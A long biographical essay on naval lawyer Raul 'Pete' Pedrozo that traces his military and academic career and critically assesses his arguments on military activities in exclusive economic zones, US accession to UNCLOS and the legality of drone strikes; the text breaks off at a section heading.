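# Raul "Pete" Pedrozo: from Navy judge advocate to the Howard S. Levie Chair

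## Career: the Army, the Navy, the Pentagon and the Naval War College

Raul "Pete" Pedrozo is an American lawyer and retired Navy captain who teaches international law at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. He served in the military for more than three decades and spent most of that time advising commanders and Pentagon officials on what ships, aircraft and troops may legally do.

Pedrozo helps write the manuals that naval officers consult on whether a vessel with no one on board can be a warship. Navies now operate such vessels and have only recently had to consider this question, on which lawyers still disagree. The 1982 treaty that defines a warship requires, among other things, a crew under military discipline, and the rights to attack, blockade and capture at sea belong to warships. According to Small Wars Journal's *Raul (Pete) Pedrozo*, a contributor biography, he co-wrote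 the Newport Manual, which restates the law of naval warfare, and the annotated supplement to the Commander's Handbook, the legal manual of the US sea services. Earlier in his career, he had to use such manuals himself.

A judge advocate is a military officer who serves as a lawyer. In the US Navy, judge advocates make up the Judge Advocate General's Corps. Junior ones prosecute and defend sailors at courts-martial, draft wills and look into accidents. A staff judge advocate is the principal legal adviser to a military commander. Much of that job is office work on ethics rules, spending law and internal inquiries, but it also covers rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. The commander makes the decisions and answers for them, so a staff judge advocate who wants to influence them has to be persuasive and give advice before the plan is settled.

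The basic text for a naval lawyer is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The United States has not joined it but treats most of it as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice. Under UNCLOS, the territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast and belongs to the coastal state, but foreign ships keep a right of "innocent passage", meaning continuous transit that does not harm the state's peace, good order or security. Beyond it, out to 200 nautical miles, is the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), where the coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources, while everyone else keeps the freedom to sail and fly. For most of his career, Pedrozo has taken part in a long-running dispute over how much military activity that freedom includes.

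### From the Army to Pacific Command

Pedrozo enlisted in the US Army in May 1974 and served until March 1981 at several American bases and at Camp Ames in Korea, according to his CV, hosted by the U.S. Naval War College. He earned a degree in police administration from Eastern Kentucky University in 1980 and a law degree from Ohio State University in 1983. The first Navy posting on his CV began in July 1984 in Guam, where he was head trial counsel, the chief prosecutor of the local naval legal office.

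After two years as a prosecutor, Pedrozo worked for the command that ran the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft. In October 1987 he took his first post as a staff judge advocate, serving the admiral in charge of Carrier Group Two aboard the carrier USS Coral Sea. He then became the lawyer for the US naval command and naval station in Panama, where he stayed until August 1990. He was there when American forces invaded in December 1989 to remove Manuel Noriega. During the invasion he advised the commander of a task force called Semper Fi and led a platoon of its auxiliary security force.

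He then taught criminal law and trial advocacy at the Naval Justice School for two years, and in 1993 earned a master's degree in international and comparative law at Georgetown with the highest average in his class. After that he worked almost entirely on international law, whereas nearly all his earlier work had been military justice or general legal advice to commanders.

From June 1993 to May 1997, Pedrozo worked in the international and operational law division of the Navy's Judge Advocate General. He headed, in turn, its branches for immigration, international agreements, environmental law and, from 1995, the law of the sea. For part of 1994 he was also staff judge advocate to Joint Task Force Provide Promise, the American relief operation in the former Yugoslavia, and to the US contingent in the UN force there.

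From June 1997 to November 2001 he worked at the Pentagon as special assistant to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. His subjects ranged from child soldiers and the International Criminal Court to space law and China. He also sat on American delegations to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping; to the civil aviation body; to meetings of the "major maritime powers", a group of six that included Russia; and to talks with Indonesia and the Philippines about the routes that foreign ships may take through an archipelago. He then spent eleven months as Deputy Assistant Judge Advocate General for international and operational law. A biography on the website UNCLOS Debate describes him as a former head of the whole division, which probably refers to this job, since his 1990s posts were only in branches of it.

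In October 2002 he became the top lawyer of Naval Special Warfare Command, which runs the Navy SEALs. In May 2005 he became staff judge advocate of US Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces across Asia and the Pacific. He held that post, the most senior of his uniformed career, for four years. His duties included leading or joining legal exchanges with about eighteen governments and militaries, including those of China, Russia, Vietnam and Taiwan.

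Some of the dates on the CV overlap. The carrier group post ends in October 1988, but the Panama post starts in May of that year. The five-month overlap is unexplained, and one of the dates may be wrong. The overlap in 1994 is easier to explain, because officers often leave a desk job for a temporary deployment and then return to it.

### The Black Sea, the smuggling protocol and the EP-3

Three episodes on Pedrozo's CV show more of what a naval lawyer does than a list of posts can. The CV is the only source here for his part in them, and it states his role but not the advice he gave.

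The earliest is the Black Sea bumping incident of 12 February 1988, when the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron deliberately sailed within 12 miles of the coast of Crimea, then Soviet. Two Soviet warships told them to leave and then steered into them, causing light damage. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships innocent passage only along designated routes, and the Soviet Union had designated none in the Black Sea. UNCLOS lets a coastal state prescribe sea lanes where safety of navigation requires them. The United States replied that this power to arrange traffic did not let a state close a whole coast to warships by designating no lanes there.

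Pedrozo, then with Carrier Group Two, was legal adviser to the officer who investigated the collision. A lawyer in that seat helps to frame the questions and to tie the findings to a rule. In this case the rule made small facts important. A ship that gathers intelligence against the coast it is passing is no longer in innocent passage, so it mattered what Yorktown and Caron had been doing on the way through, as well as where they were and who turned into whom. The two governments settled the legal point in September 1989 with a joint statement that all ships have the right of innocent passage, warships included, whatever their cargo, armament or means of propulsion, and that they need neither give notice nor ask permission. (The statement has nothing about crews. In 1989 nobody had much reason to put it in.)

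In the late 1990s Pedrozo represented the Defense Department in the American delegation negotiating a UN convention against transnational organised crime and an add-on treaty, or protocol, against the smuggling of migrants. According to his U.S. Naval War College CV, he was the lead US negotiator for the protocol's maritime chapter. He received a State Department award for this work. In the same years, delegates at the IMO elected him chairman of the working group that drafted guidelines on the illegal transport of migrants by sea.

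On the high seas, a ship answers to the state whose flag it flies, so a foreign patrol that suspects it of carrying smuggled people generally cannot board without that state's permission. Under the protocol, which the UN General Assembly adopted in November 2000, a patrolling state with reasonable grounds for suspicion asks the flag state to confirm the ship's registration, then requests permission to board and search. The flag state may attach conditions. If the ship turns out to have no nationality, the patrol may board without permission. Whoever boards must treat the people on the ship humanely and keep them safe. Only warships, military aircraft, and other vessels or aircraft clearly marked as on government service and authorised for the task may carry out these operations, so here too, what a crew may lawfully do depends on the legal class of its vessel.

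The best known of the three began on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, outside China's territorial sea. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 came down without clearance at a military airfield on the island of Hainan, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Trouble had been building. Nine days before the collision, as Pedrozo (2009), in *Close Encounters at Sea*, recounts, a Chinese frigate confronted the American survey ship USNS Bowditch in the Yellow Sea and ordered it out of China's claimed EEZ. Bowditch, an unarmed auxiliary, left; the US embassy protested; the ship then returned with an armed escort. (The article is mainly about a later confrontation, the Impeccable incident of 2009.)

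Pedrozo lists himself as legal adviser to the delegation that negotiated the crew's release, to the later talks with China, and to a special meeting under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement through which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The United States argued that the plane had been using the freedom of overflight that every state has above an EEZ, that an aircraft in distress may land where it can, and that a military aircraft keeps its sovereign immunity on the ground, so Chinese personnel had no right to board it or take it apart. China argued that spying off its coast abused that freedom, and that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without permission.

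The United States secured the crew's release without resolving those arguments. It sent a letter saying that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance, but admitted no breach of law. China returned the aircraft in pieces in July. The two countries disagreed over the EEZ on the same grounds in the Impeccable incident eight years later. Pedrozo stayed on as legal adviser to the consultative talks until 2005, and seems to have come away wary of trying to fix the problem with more agreements of that sort. In 2012 he published an article whose title calls an incidents-at-sea agreement with China "a recipe for disaster".

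### The Naval War College and the Levie Chair

Pedrozo left Pacific Command in May 2009 and joined the Naval War College the same month as an associate professor. He had already taught for the college's distance-learning programme from 1994 to 2005, first in Washington and then in San Diego. His CV lists seven articles and papers from 1993 to 2000, none from 2001 to 2007, and about eighteen from 2008 to 2011, including one on the use of drones against terrorists. The earliest was an attack on an American dolphin-protection law as an "unreasonable extension" of US jurisdiction.

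He retired from the Navy around then, but the CV gives no date. Several biographies, including the U.S. Naval War College's *Raul A.F. Pedrozo, J.D., LL.M*, credit him with 34 years of active duty. Those years cannot all have been in the Navy, because 34 years from the Guam posting would run to 2018, and the biography at UNCLOS Debate, written while he was still an associate professor and so no later than May 2014, already describes him as retired. The only reading that fits is that the total includes his nearly seven years in the Army. By that inference, he retired in about 2010 or 2011, soon after the move to Newport.

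He left full-time teaching in 2014 and kept a tie to the college as a senior research fellow until 2020. From April 2015 to July 2018 he was deputy general counsel of the Defense POW/MIA Accounting Agency, which searches for the remains of Americans missing from past wars. In July 2018 he went back to his old headquarters, by now renamed Indo-Pacific Command, as its principal deputy staff judge advocate, this time as a civilian. (The biography at Articles of War's *Prof Raul (Pete) Pedrozo* has him joining the college from this post, which is true of his return and skips the five years he had already taught there.)

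Pedrozo's CV lists different subjects for his two stints at the same command, nine years apart. The list for 2005 to 2009 includes counter-terrorism, rules of engagement, cyber operations and space law, but not weapons that run without a human operator. The list for 2018 to 2020 includes "autonomous weapons systems" and the sovereign immunity of ships and aircraft. A CV is limited evidence of how his work changed, because people describe old jobs in whatever words seem useful later. Still, the change fits what was happening at sea, and in 2019, while he held the post, a book on the South China Sea included his chapter on how the United States uses crewless vessels there.

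He left Indo-Pacific Command in August 2020 and returned to Newport to take the Levie Chair. The CV, which dates from about January 2021, lists the chair as his current position, and he lectured under that title on 9 April 2021 at the International Maritime Law Institute in Malta, according to IMLI (2021). So he took it up in the second half of 2020 or very soon after. Lawfare's *Raul "Pete" Pedrozo*, a biography that names the chair, appears beside articles he wrote for that site in 2016, but it was written later and is not evidence that he held the chair that year.

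Howard Levie (1907–2009) was an Army judge advocate who reviewed Japanese war crimes trials for General Douglas MacArthur and was the main drafter of the armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953. He retired as a colonel in 1963, taught law at Saint Louis University, and became a leading authority on prisoners of war. He held the Naval War College's Charles H. Stockton Chair of International Law in 1971 and returned to the college as a lecturer after retiring from Saint Louis. The college created a chair in his name in 1994, originally for operational law. Its collection of his papers, *Levie on the Law of War* (1998), is mostly about prisoners, war crimes and weapons, with a few pieces on fighting at sea.

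At least two well-known scholars held the chair before Pedrozo. James Kraska, his co-author on books about maritime security, held it before moving to the Stockton Chair, according to Defence IQ's *Dr. James Kraska*. Michael Schmitt, a retired Air Force officer best known for his work on the law of cyber operations, received the title in about 2018, judging from the University of Exeter's undated *Professor Michael Schmitt named the Howard S. Levie Professor of Law*, which mentions an award for 2017–2018.

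The post is a professorship in the Stockton Center for International Law, the college's research department for the subject. Its professors teach, publish and advise the fleet, and legal academics elsewhere do versions of the same work. The U.S. Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law* also describes the center as the "primary review authority" for the Commander's Handbook, the text that American naval officers use as their guide to the law. Few legal academics elsewhere have such a role. Pedrozo's articles are still not official, and the government may or may not share the positions he argues for. The college's biography of him carries the usual notice that the linked material does not necessarily reflect the views of the college, the Navy or the Defense Department.

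Pedrozo is also one of two American representatives in the group of experts revising the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of armed conflict at sea produced by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Italy. The manual is not binding, but navies and scholars in many countries cite it. The 1994 text defines a warship in nearly the same words as UNCLOS, including the requirement of a crew, so its revisers can hardly avoid the question of uncrewed vessels.

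Pedrozo probably still holds the Levie Chair in December 2026, though neither source that names him as its holder carries a date from late 2026. The Small Wars Journal biography lists a publication from 2025, so it is no older than that. American Affairs' *Pete Pedrozo* also names him as Levie Chair, beside an article defending the Trump administration's attack on what it calls narcoterrorists. The college itself is in some upheaval. *The Hegseth Grenade* (Rubel, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told students and faculty in Newport that the military's schools had become too civilian, and announced a memorandum ordering them to rebuild their courses around warfighting. It is not yet clear how this will affect a civilian professor of the law of armed conflict.

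## The books with James Kraska and the right to operate off foreign coasts

Pedrozo wrote his two books on the peacetime law of the sea with James Kraska, another former Navy judge advocate, who held the Levie Chair before him. Kraska has two graduate law degrees from the University of Virginia and published his own book on sea power and the law in 2011.

Kraska and Pedrozo's first joint book, *International Maritime Security Law* (2013), is a 942-page reference work organised around threats that fall between ordinary crime and war, such as piracy, smuggling, terrorism at sea and efforts by coastal states to keep foreign navies out. They argue that the rules for handling these threats now form a field of their own. A coast guard crew boarding a suspect ship may need the law of the sea to justify the boarding, criminal law for the arrest and human rights law for the treatment of the people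 on board, and Kraska and Pedrozo treat these bodies of law as one network. Christian Bueger of Cardiff University, in praise quoted by the publisher, expected the book to be a main resource "for years to come". Lobanov and Anyanova (2015), reviewing it for the Moscow Journal of International Law, thought it could be useful to a wide range of readers.

The second book, *The Free Sea* (Kraska and Pedrozo, 2018), is a history and is much shorter. It goes incident by incident from the undeclared naval war with France in 1798 to present-day operations in the South China Sea, covering the Gulf of Tonkin and North Korea's seizure of the spy ship USS Pueblo along the way. Eram Mahtab notes in a *Book Review* that the title comes from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who published *Mare Liberum* in 1609. Kraska and Pedrozo argue that the United States has had to defend free navigation for two centuries,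 often from a weak position, and should keep doing so.

The reviewer in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Free Sea* (2018) found the book a diplomatic, naval, commercial and political history, and liked its picture of America as a "sometimes vulnerable" maritime power. Naval Institute Press advertises Kraska and Pedrozo's book with a reviewer's description of it as "a handbook for action" in the Naval War College Review, a journal of the college where both men have taught. Admiral Timothy Keating, who led Pacific Command while Pedrozo was its lawyer, also endorsed the book.

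### The argument for operating without consent

In most of his writing about China, Pedrozo claims that a navy may survey, spy and hold exercises in another state's EEZ without asking that state's permission. Pedrozo (2014) makes the case at length in *Military Activities in the Exclusive Economic Zone* and calls the right "absolute". EEZs cover 38 percent of the world's oceans, and lawyers counted all of that area as high seas before UNCLOS.

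He begins with Article 56, which gives the coastal state "sovereign rights" over natural resources and jurisdiction over most offshore installations, marine scientific research and the protection of the environment. The article does not include security among these powers. He argues that the negotiators chose the term "sovereign rights" to distinguish them from the full sovereignty that a state has over its territorial sea.

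Everyone else's position rests on Article 58. Under it, all states keep in the EEZ the freedoms of navigation and overflight that Article 87 lists for the high seas, along with "other internationally lawful uses of the sea" related to them. Pedrozo reads that phrase to include intelligence collection, naval surveys, war games, weapons tests and refuelling at sea. A critic could answer that Article 86 leaves the EEZ out of the high seas, so the old freedoms lapsed there in 1982. Pedrozo replies that the article's second sentence expressly preserves the freedoms states enjoy under Article 58.

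UNCLOS has no clause that permits spying in the EEZ, but Pedrozo argues that it is lawful because the treaty does not prohibit it there. Article 19 bars ships in innocent passage from gathering intelligence, practising with weapons, launching aircraft or surveying, but it applies only in the territorial sea, and the part of the treaty on the EEZ has no such list. He also relies on the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

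Coastal states control marine scientific research in the EEZ, so Pedrozo must also argue that surveys are a separate activity. Articles 19 and 40 of UNCLOS cover both research and surveys, while Article 56 mentions only research, and he infers that the drafters left surveys free. That is a reasonable reading of the text. But UNCLOS defines neither activity, as he acknowledges, and he writes that six of the US Navy's ships carry out "acoustic, biological, physical and geophysical surveys", which sounds much like oceanography. Sam Bateman, a retired Australian naval officer, agreed with most of Pedrozo's case, but in *A Response to Pedrozo* (2011) he disputed how Pedrozo related hydrographic surveys to scientific research. Bateman's subtitle refers to the "wider utility" of these surveys.

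UNCLOS also requires a foreign navy to show "due regard" for the coastal state's rights and duties, and the coastal state to show it for the rights of other states. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, the United States accused China of breaching this duty. But the duty protects only rights that a state already has, so it cannot settle the argument. A destroyer that fires live rounds through a fishing fleet fails to show due regard for the coastal state's fisheries. Whether a ship listening for submarines also breaches the duty depends on whether the coastal state has any security rights in the zone, which is the question in dispute.

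For the drafting history, Pedrozo relies partly on a statement by the major maritime powers that military operations had always been lawful uses of the sea and would remain so in the EEZ. The statement is good evidence of what those powers wanted, but Tommy Koh of Singapore, who presided over the negotiations, is a better witness. According to *The United States, China, and Freedom of Navigation*, Koh conceded that the text was not explicit about military activity, but recalled a "general understanding" that the text would permit it.

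Past naval practice also supports Pedrozo's position. During the Cold War, Soviet intelligence ships watched NATO fleets from just outside other countries' territorial seas, and NATO governments accepted this as lawful. At the UN Security Council, Soviet delegates rejected the idea that a coastal state could interfere with intelligence flights beyond its airspace.

By Pedrozo's count, eighteen states claim to regulate or forbid foreign military activity in their EEZs, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and China. That is too many to dismiss as "a handful of rogue coastal States", as he describes those that object to foreign surveys. His count rises to thirty when he includes states that claim an oversized territorial sea or security powers in the contiguous zone (the belt out to 24 miles). Of these, he says, only China, North Korea and Peru have used force. His example for North Korea is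 the seizure of the Pueblo in 1968, well before EEZs existed.

### The Impeccable incident

USNS Impeccable is an American surveillance ship built to tow long sonar arrays. On 8 March 2009 it was working about 75 miles from Hainan, where, according to FAS's *US-Chinese Anti-Submarine Cat and Mouse Game in South China Sea*, China had begun to operate new nuclear submarines from a base near Yulin. Five Chinese vessels surrounded the ship: a navy intelligence vessel, patrol ships from the fisheries agency and the State Oceanic Administration, and two small cargo ships. The cargo ships came within 25 metres and forced Impeccable into an emergency stop. A few days earlier, a Chinese patrol aircraft had made twelve low passes over its sister surveillance ship Victorious in the Yellow Sea.

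Pedrozo was still Pacific Command's staff judge advocate. Sixteen days later RSIS, a research school in Singapore, published his commentary *In Defence of High Seas Freedoms* (2009), which argued that the freedoms in the EEZ are "qualitatively and quantitatively the same" as those beyond it. His longer article on the incident, *Close Encounters at Sea*, came out that summer.

On his premises, China had no right to stop the ship. It was 75 miles offshore, well outside the territorial sea but inside the EEZ, where China's rights concern resources, and it was not looking for fish or oil. Tracking submarines is military data collection, so it needs no consent under the rules on scientific research and counts as a lawful use of the sea under Article 58.

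China's objection is still easy to understand. According to FAS, the Navy was collecting data on the submarines and the sea floor partly to hunt those submarines more efficiently in a war. But even if Impeccable needed permission, that would not excuse what the cargo ships did. A state-owned ship on government service has sovereign immunity, and the rules against collisions apply to everyone, so China could protest but could not lawfully run at Impeccable.

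The American case had critics outside China. Valencia (2009), in *Not an Impeccable Argument*, called it "fundamentally flawed" for relying heavily on an interpretation of UNCLOS. Hamzah (2009), a former head of Malaysia's maritime institute, urged Washington to ratify the treaty and argued that military activity in other countries' EEZs damages confidence whether or not it is legal.

The standoff ended without an agreement on the law. According to a case study by AMTI, a maritime project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Chinese state media announced on 20 March that the military was ready to end the standoff. Within weeks Chinese fishing boats were harassing Victorious again. In July 2013 a Chinese patrol vessel told Impeccable to stop surveillance in the East China Sea.

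### China's case and the exchange with Zhang Haiwen

In March 2010 the Chinese Journal of International Law published an article by Pedrozo on the right to conduct military activities in China's EEZ, followed directly by a reply from Zhang Haiwen. She worked at the research institute of the State Oceanic Administration, the agency that had sent one of the five ships. Her title asks whether he was safeguarding freedom of navigation or the "maritime hegemony" of the United States.

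The Chinese position does not deny that foreign warships may cross an EEZ. Ren and Cheng, who set out that position in an article, argue that the freedoms of navigation and overflight there cover only activity that is peaceful and does not threaten the coastal state. They regard military surveys, manoeuvres and reconnaissance as "a form of battlefield preparation", and argue that ships able to do scientific research need the coastal state's consent even when the survey is military. A Chinese legal article, *On the Rights and Obligations of Military Activities*, goes further, holding that foreign ships and aircraft have only a freedom of "passage" through the zone.

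Some writers elsewhere reach similar conclusions. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that UNCLOS does not assign the right to hold military exercises in an EEZ, and argues that such a right should go to the coastal state because its security interests generally outweigh those of others. The coastal state may then require consent "with absolute discretion". Article 59 offers some support, since under it states resolve conflicts over unassigned rights by equity, weighing the interests of both parties and of the international community.

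Pedrozo answered in 2011 with *Responding to Ms. Zhang's Talking Points on the EEZ*. He described the drafting of Article 86, in which negotiators worked from the fourth session onward to keep high-seas rules in force in the EEZ unless they conflicted with the coastal state's specific rights. He also listed China among the countries whose ships collect military data around the world.

The two sides agree that Article 56 covers resources and Article 58 protects navigation, but they disagree about activities the treaty does not mention. Pedrozo argues that a use of the sea that was lawful before 1982 stays lawful unless the treaty prohibits it. His opponents argue that the EEZ was a new zone with a new balance of rights, so a foreign navy must show that the treaty gave it the right. The argument about "peaceful purposes" raises the same question, because Pedrozo counts any military activity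 consistent with the UN Charter as peaceful. Koh's testimony and decades of naval practice make Pedrozo's answer the better one for surveillance and exercises. His answer is weaker for surveys, and "absolute" is too strong for a right that the treaty subjects to due regard.

China's conduct has since undercut its argument. In June 2013 Chinese officers confirmed at a conference in Singapore that their navy had sent ships into the American EEZ, according to UNCLOS Debate's *China conducts military activities in foreign EEZs*. The United States accepts such visits as lawful.

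### Whether to join UNCLOS

Pedrozo (2010), in *Is it Time for the United States to Join*, argued that the United States had no need to join UNCLOS, though he relies heavily on it. He was responding to a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that urged accession. He wrote that the navigation rules are already customary law and that American ships had used them for decades without membership. He also saw little value in a seat on the commission that reviews claims to the continental shelf, the seabed extending from a state's coast. Its 21 members serve as individual experts and can only make recommendations. He argued that the country needed a consistent policy and "a strong Navy".

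He also complained that the flag-state rule, Article 92 of UNCLOS, shields North Korean and Iranian arms shipments. This is a poor reason to stay out of the convention, because the United States accepted the same rule in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and is bound by it either way.

Cartner and Gold (2011), in *Commentary in Reply*, thought Pedrozo was measuring the wrong thing. They argued that national security is based on trade, which depends on predictable rules, and that a near-universal treaty supplies these better than custom. They compared a country outside the treaty to someone who files a brief in other people's lawsuit, which the court need not read. A seat on the continental shelf commission, they said, would at least let the United States see what other states were planning. They added that the United States still had not accepted the treaty's seabed-mining rules, although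 negotiators had rewritten them to meet American objections and 140 states had accepted the result.

Pedrozo's *A Response to Cartner's and Gold's Commentary* (2011) conceded more than the first article did. He agreed "completely" that UNCLOS reduces uncertainty for states claiming an extended shelf, and agreed in theory that a written treaty is better than custom. But he pointed out that members of the commission swear to act impartially and to take no government's instructions, so an American who reported back to Washington would be a "double-agent". His main objection was that membership does not change how states behave. About 26 states claimed authority over military activities out to 200 miles, and he saw no reason to think China would give up its claim because the United States had signed.

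He is probably right on that last point. China has belonged to UNCLOS since 1996 and makes its claims as a member. Joining would not let the United States take the dispute to compulsory arbitration either, because parties may exclude disputes over military activities and China did so in 2006. Cartner and Gold have the stronger argument on influence, which is harder to measure. Pedrozo later saw some use in joining. In Spangler and Pedrozo (2016), *Interview with Raul (Pete) Pedrozo*, he allowed that it would remove a common objection to the American position. A writer for Asia Times raised that objection at once in answering a later article of his, noting that "the US is not a party to UNCLOS".

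### From the 2021 papers to the present

In 2021 the college's journal published a series of twelve short papers by Pedrozo for Indo-Pacific Command, on subjects from international straits to air defence zones. Two serving officers edited *Military Activities in the EEZ*, and a Marine colonel approved it. The paper describes a "majority view" that all nations have "an absolute right" to conduct military activities in exclusive economic zones, in almost the same words Pedrozo had used under his own name in 2014. The papers carry the usual disclaimer that they do not necessarily state government views, but *China's Excessive Maritime Claims* includes a pledge that the command will keep challenging those claims until China revises them.

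In *Maintaining Freedom of Navigation and Overflight in the Exclusive Economic Zone*, Pedrozo (2020) describes the zone as a "package deal" in which coastal states got the resources and everyone else kept the freedoms they already had.

Scholars have not settled the matter since. Sun (2025), in *Military Activities*, accepts that all states may conduct military activities in the EEZ for peaceful purposes, but notes that UNCLOS omits military security interests and that both coastal and foreign states claim them. Her chapter is in the part of the book on "unattributed rights", a heading Pedrozo would presumably reject. In August 2025 a research institute under a Chinese ministry published a long legal critique of American freedom-of-navigation practice. The East is Read carried it as *A Legal Assessment of the United States' "Freedom of Navigation" from Beijing*. Its editor, who complains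 that much Chinese policy research amounts to "glorified op-eds", was pleasantly surprised to find 123 footnotes in the critique.

China's interests may be changing faster than its legal arguments. The Quincy Institute's *Promoting Peace and Stability in the Maritime Order Amid China's Rise* describes a little-noticed change in Beijing's position on freedom of navigation over the past decade, and connects it with China's own navy and research ships. Because China's navy operates off Guam and Hawaii, it has less to gain from a rule that would require it to ask the coastal state for permission.

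## Armed drones and self-defence against non-state groups

Pedrozo's first article on unmanned systems, *Use of Unmanned Systems to Combat Terrorism*, was about aircraft. It defends American drone strikes on al-Qaeda and its allies in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The article appeared in *International Law and the Changing Character of War* (2011), a Naval War College volume that Pedrozo, then an associate professor there, edited with Wollschlaeger, an Army colonel.

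By his figures, the Pentagon had fewer than 50 drones in 2000 and more than 6,000 in 2008. American drones struck Pakistan 5 times in 2007, 36 times in 2008 and 53 times in Barack Obama's first year as president. The 60 strikes he gives for the first four months of 2010 are probably too many, because his figures then add up to about 150, while the New America Foundation study he uses for casualties counts 131 strikes since 2004.

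Pedrozo lists seven objections to the strikes and rejects them all. He spends a single paragraph on the claim that international law forbids advanced weapons as such, and few lawyers would disagree with him on that. The other six raise four questions: whether the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, whether a state may use self-defence against a group, whether it may do so inside a country that has not agreed, and who may operate the drone and whom it may hit. Much of the article is a reply to Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, who argued against the strikes in *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (O'Connell, 2010).

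### Whether there is an armed conflict

In an armed conflict, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter on sight unless the fighter has surrendered or is out of action, whereas human rights law otherwise allows deadly force only as a last resort to save lives. *Characterization of Remote Warfare Under IHL* (Cullen, 2017) traces the boundary to two articles that the four Geneva Conventions share. Common Article 2 covers conflicts between states, and Common Article 3 covers those "not of an international character". Neither sets a minimum level of violence. In 1995 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set one in the *Tadić* case, ruling that a state and a group are in an armed conflict when there is "protracted armed violence" between government authorities and an organised armed group.

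O'Connell argued in 2005 that al-Qaeda's attacks and the American responses were "too sporadic and low-intensity" to qualify. Pedrozo calls this argument "disingenuous, at best". He writes that terrorists have killed more innocent people since 9/11 than died on the battlefields of Afghanistan and Iraq combined. He counts more than 70 major attacks on the United States and its allies since 1993, with over 5,000 deaths, about 1,600 of them after 9/11. This count excludes civilians killed in Afghanistan and Iraq. He compares the 5,000 deaths with the number of American soldiers killed in action, so his claim about deaths "since 9/11" holds only if it includes 9/11 itself.

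Even a corrected count of victims would not meet the *Tadić* test. Judges treat casualties as one sign of a conflict's intensity, but they have to come from fighting between a government and a particular organised group. Pedrozo's evidence combines al-Qaeda with the Pakistani Taliban, al-Shabab in Somalia and Americans recruited online. Several of his examples are also police successes. The FBI arrested the Times Square bomber, and the Norwegian authorities arrested three men over plots in New York and Manchester. O'Connell could cite the same cases to support her view that terrorism is a crime.

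Pedrozo had better arguments. Al-Qaeda ran training camps, attacked a warship and used Pakistan's tribal areas as a base for attacks on coalition troops in Afghanistan, where nobody doubted that there was a war. Those facts show organisation and actual fighting. Françoise Hampson, another contributor to Pedrozo and Wollschlaeger's volume, notes that the word "protracted" does not appear in Common Article 3, and that the article can apply to a conflict between one state and a group based in another. The US Supreme Court had also applied Common Article 3 to the conflict with al-Qaeda in *Hamdan* (2006), which Pedrozo cites only for a point of American law. He was probably right about the groups on the Afghan border, though not because of the number of victims. His case was weaker for a suspect in Somalia.

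Pedrozo adds that the strikes would be lawful even if human rights law applied alongside the law of armed conflict. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in hostilities are "arbitrary". But that argument also applies only if there is an armed conflict.

### Self-defence against a group

Pedrozo argues that the United States could strike in self-defence even if there was no armed conflict. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". O'Connell objected that terrorist attacks are generally crimes and that force used long after one is an unlawful reprisal. Pedrozo replies that Article 51 does not require the attacker to be a state. He also points out that after 9/11 NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time and the Organization of American States invoked its own.

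The text supports him, and so does most of that reaction, though he overstates it when he writes that the UN Security Council determined that al-Qaeda had carried out an armed attack. The Council's Resolution 1368 recognised the right of self-defence but did not name al-Qaeda or use the phrase "armed attack". The International Court of Justice also took a contrary position in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, which described Article 51 as covering an attack by one state on another. Pedrozo discusses that opinion at length in connection with human rights but does not address this passage.

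Pedrozo is less convincing on timing. He holds that a state may act before an imminent attack, and that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". His main authority is the 2006 US National Security Strategy, in which the government claimed a right to act even when it does not know the time or place of the enemy's attack. But a government cannot establish international law by announcing its own policy. The classic American statement is much stricter. After British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in US waters in 1837, Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that self-defence required a necessity leaving "no moment for deliberation". Pedrozo uses the *Caroline* as a precedent but leaves out Webster's test. On his reading, the United States may keep striking until it has eliminated the threat, which could take decades.

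### Strikes in a country that has not agreed

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars force against another state's territorial integrity. O'Connell argues that a drone strike needs the host state's consent unless that state is responsible for the targeted group's actions. Pakistan's position was ambiguous, because its leaders reportedly provided bases and targeting information while protesting in public. *Unmanned, Unprecedented, and Unresolved* (2011), a law review article on the same strikes, cites a newspaper report of a "quiet deal" between Pakistan and the United States. If such a deal existed, the United States needed no further argument about Pakistani sovereignty.

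Pedrozo justifies such strikes under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, as the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. If a state cannot or will not stop them, he argues, the injured state may strike them there. Pakistani forces could not reach much of the tribal areas, and the army was reluctant to fight groups in North Waziristan that attacked only in Afghanistan.

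*Corfu Channel* does not support the last step of Pedrozo's argument. The court held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, but it also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the mines without permission. Pedrozo cites only the first holding. Five of his six historical examples happened before the UN Charter restricted the use of force. One of those five is the US Navy's bombardment of Greytown, Nicaragua, in 1854, for which he relies on a judge's ruling about the president's powers under American law.

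He also cites a survey in the tribal areas in which more than two-thirds of respondents said the strikes did not violate Pakistan's sovereignty. The survey is useful evidence of local opinion, but only Pakistan's government could consent for Pakistan. His doctrine is easiest to defend when a group is attacking across a border and the state on the other side does nothing, because the victim would otherwise have to put up with the attacks. The doctrine is much harder to defend when it is used to justify strikes on people who might attack someday.

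### Who operates the drone and whom it may hit

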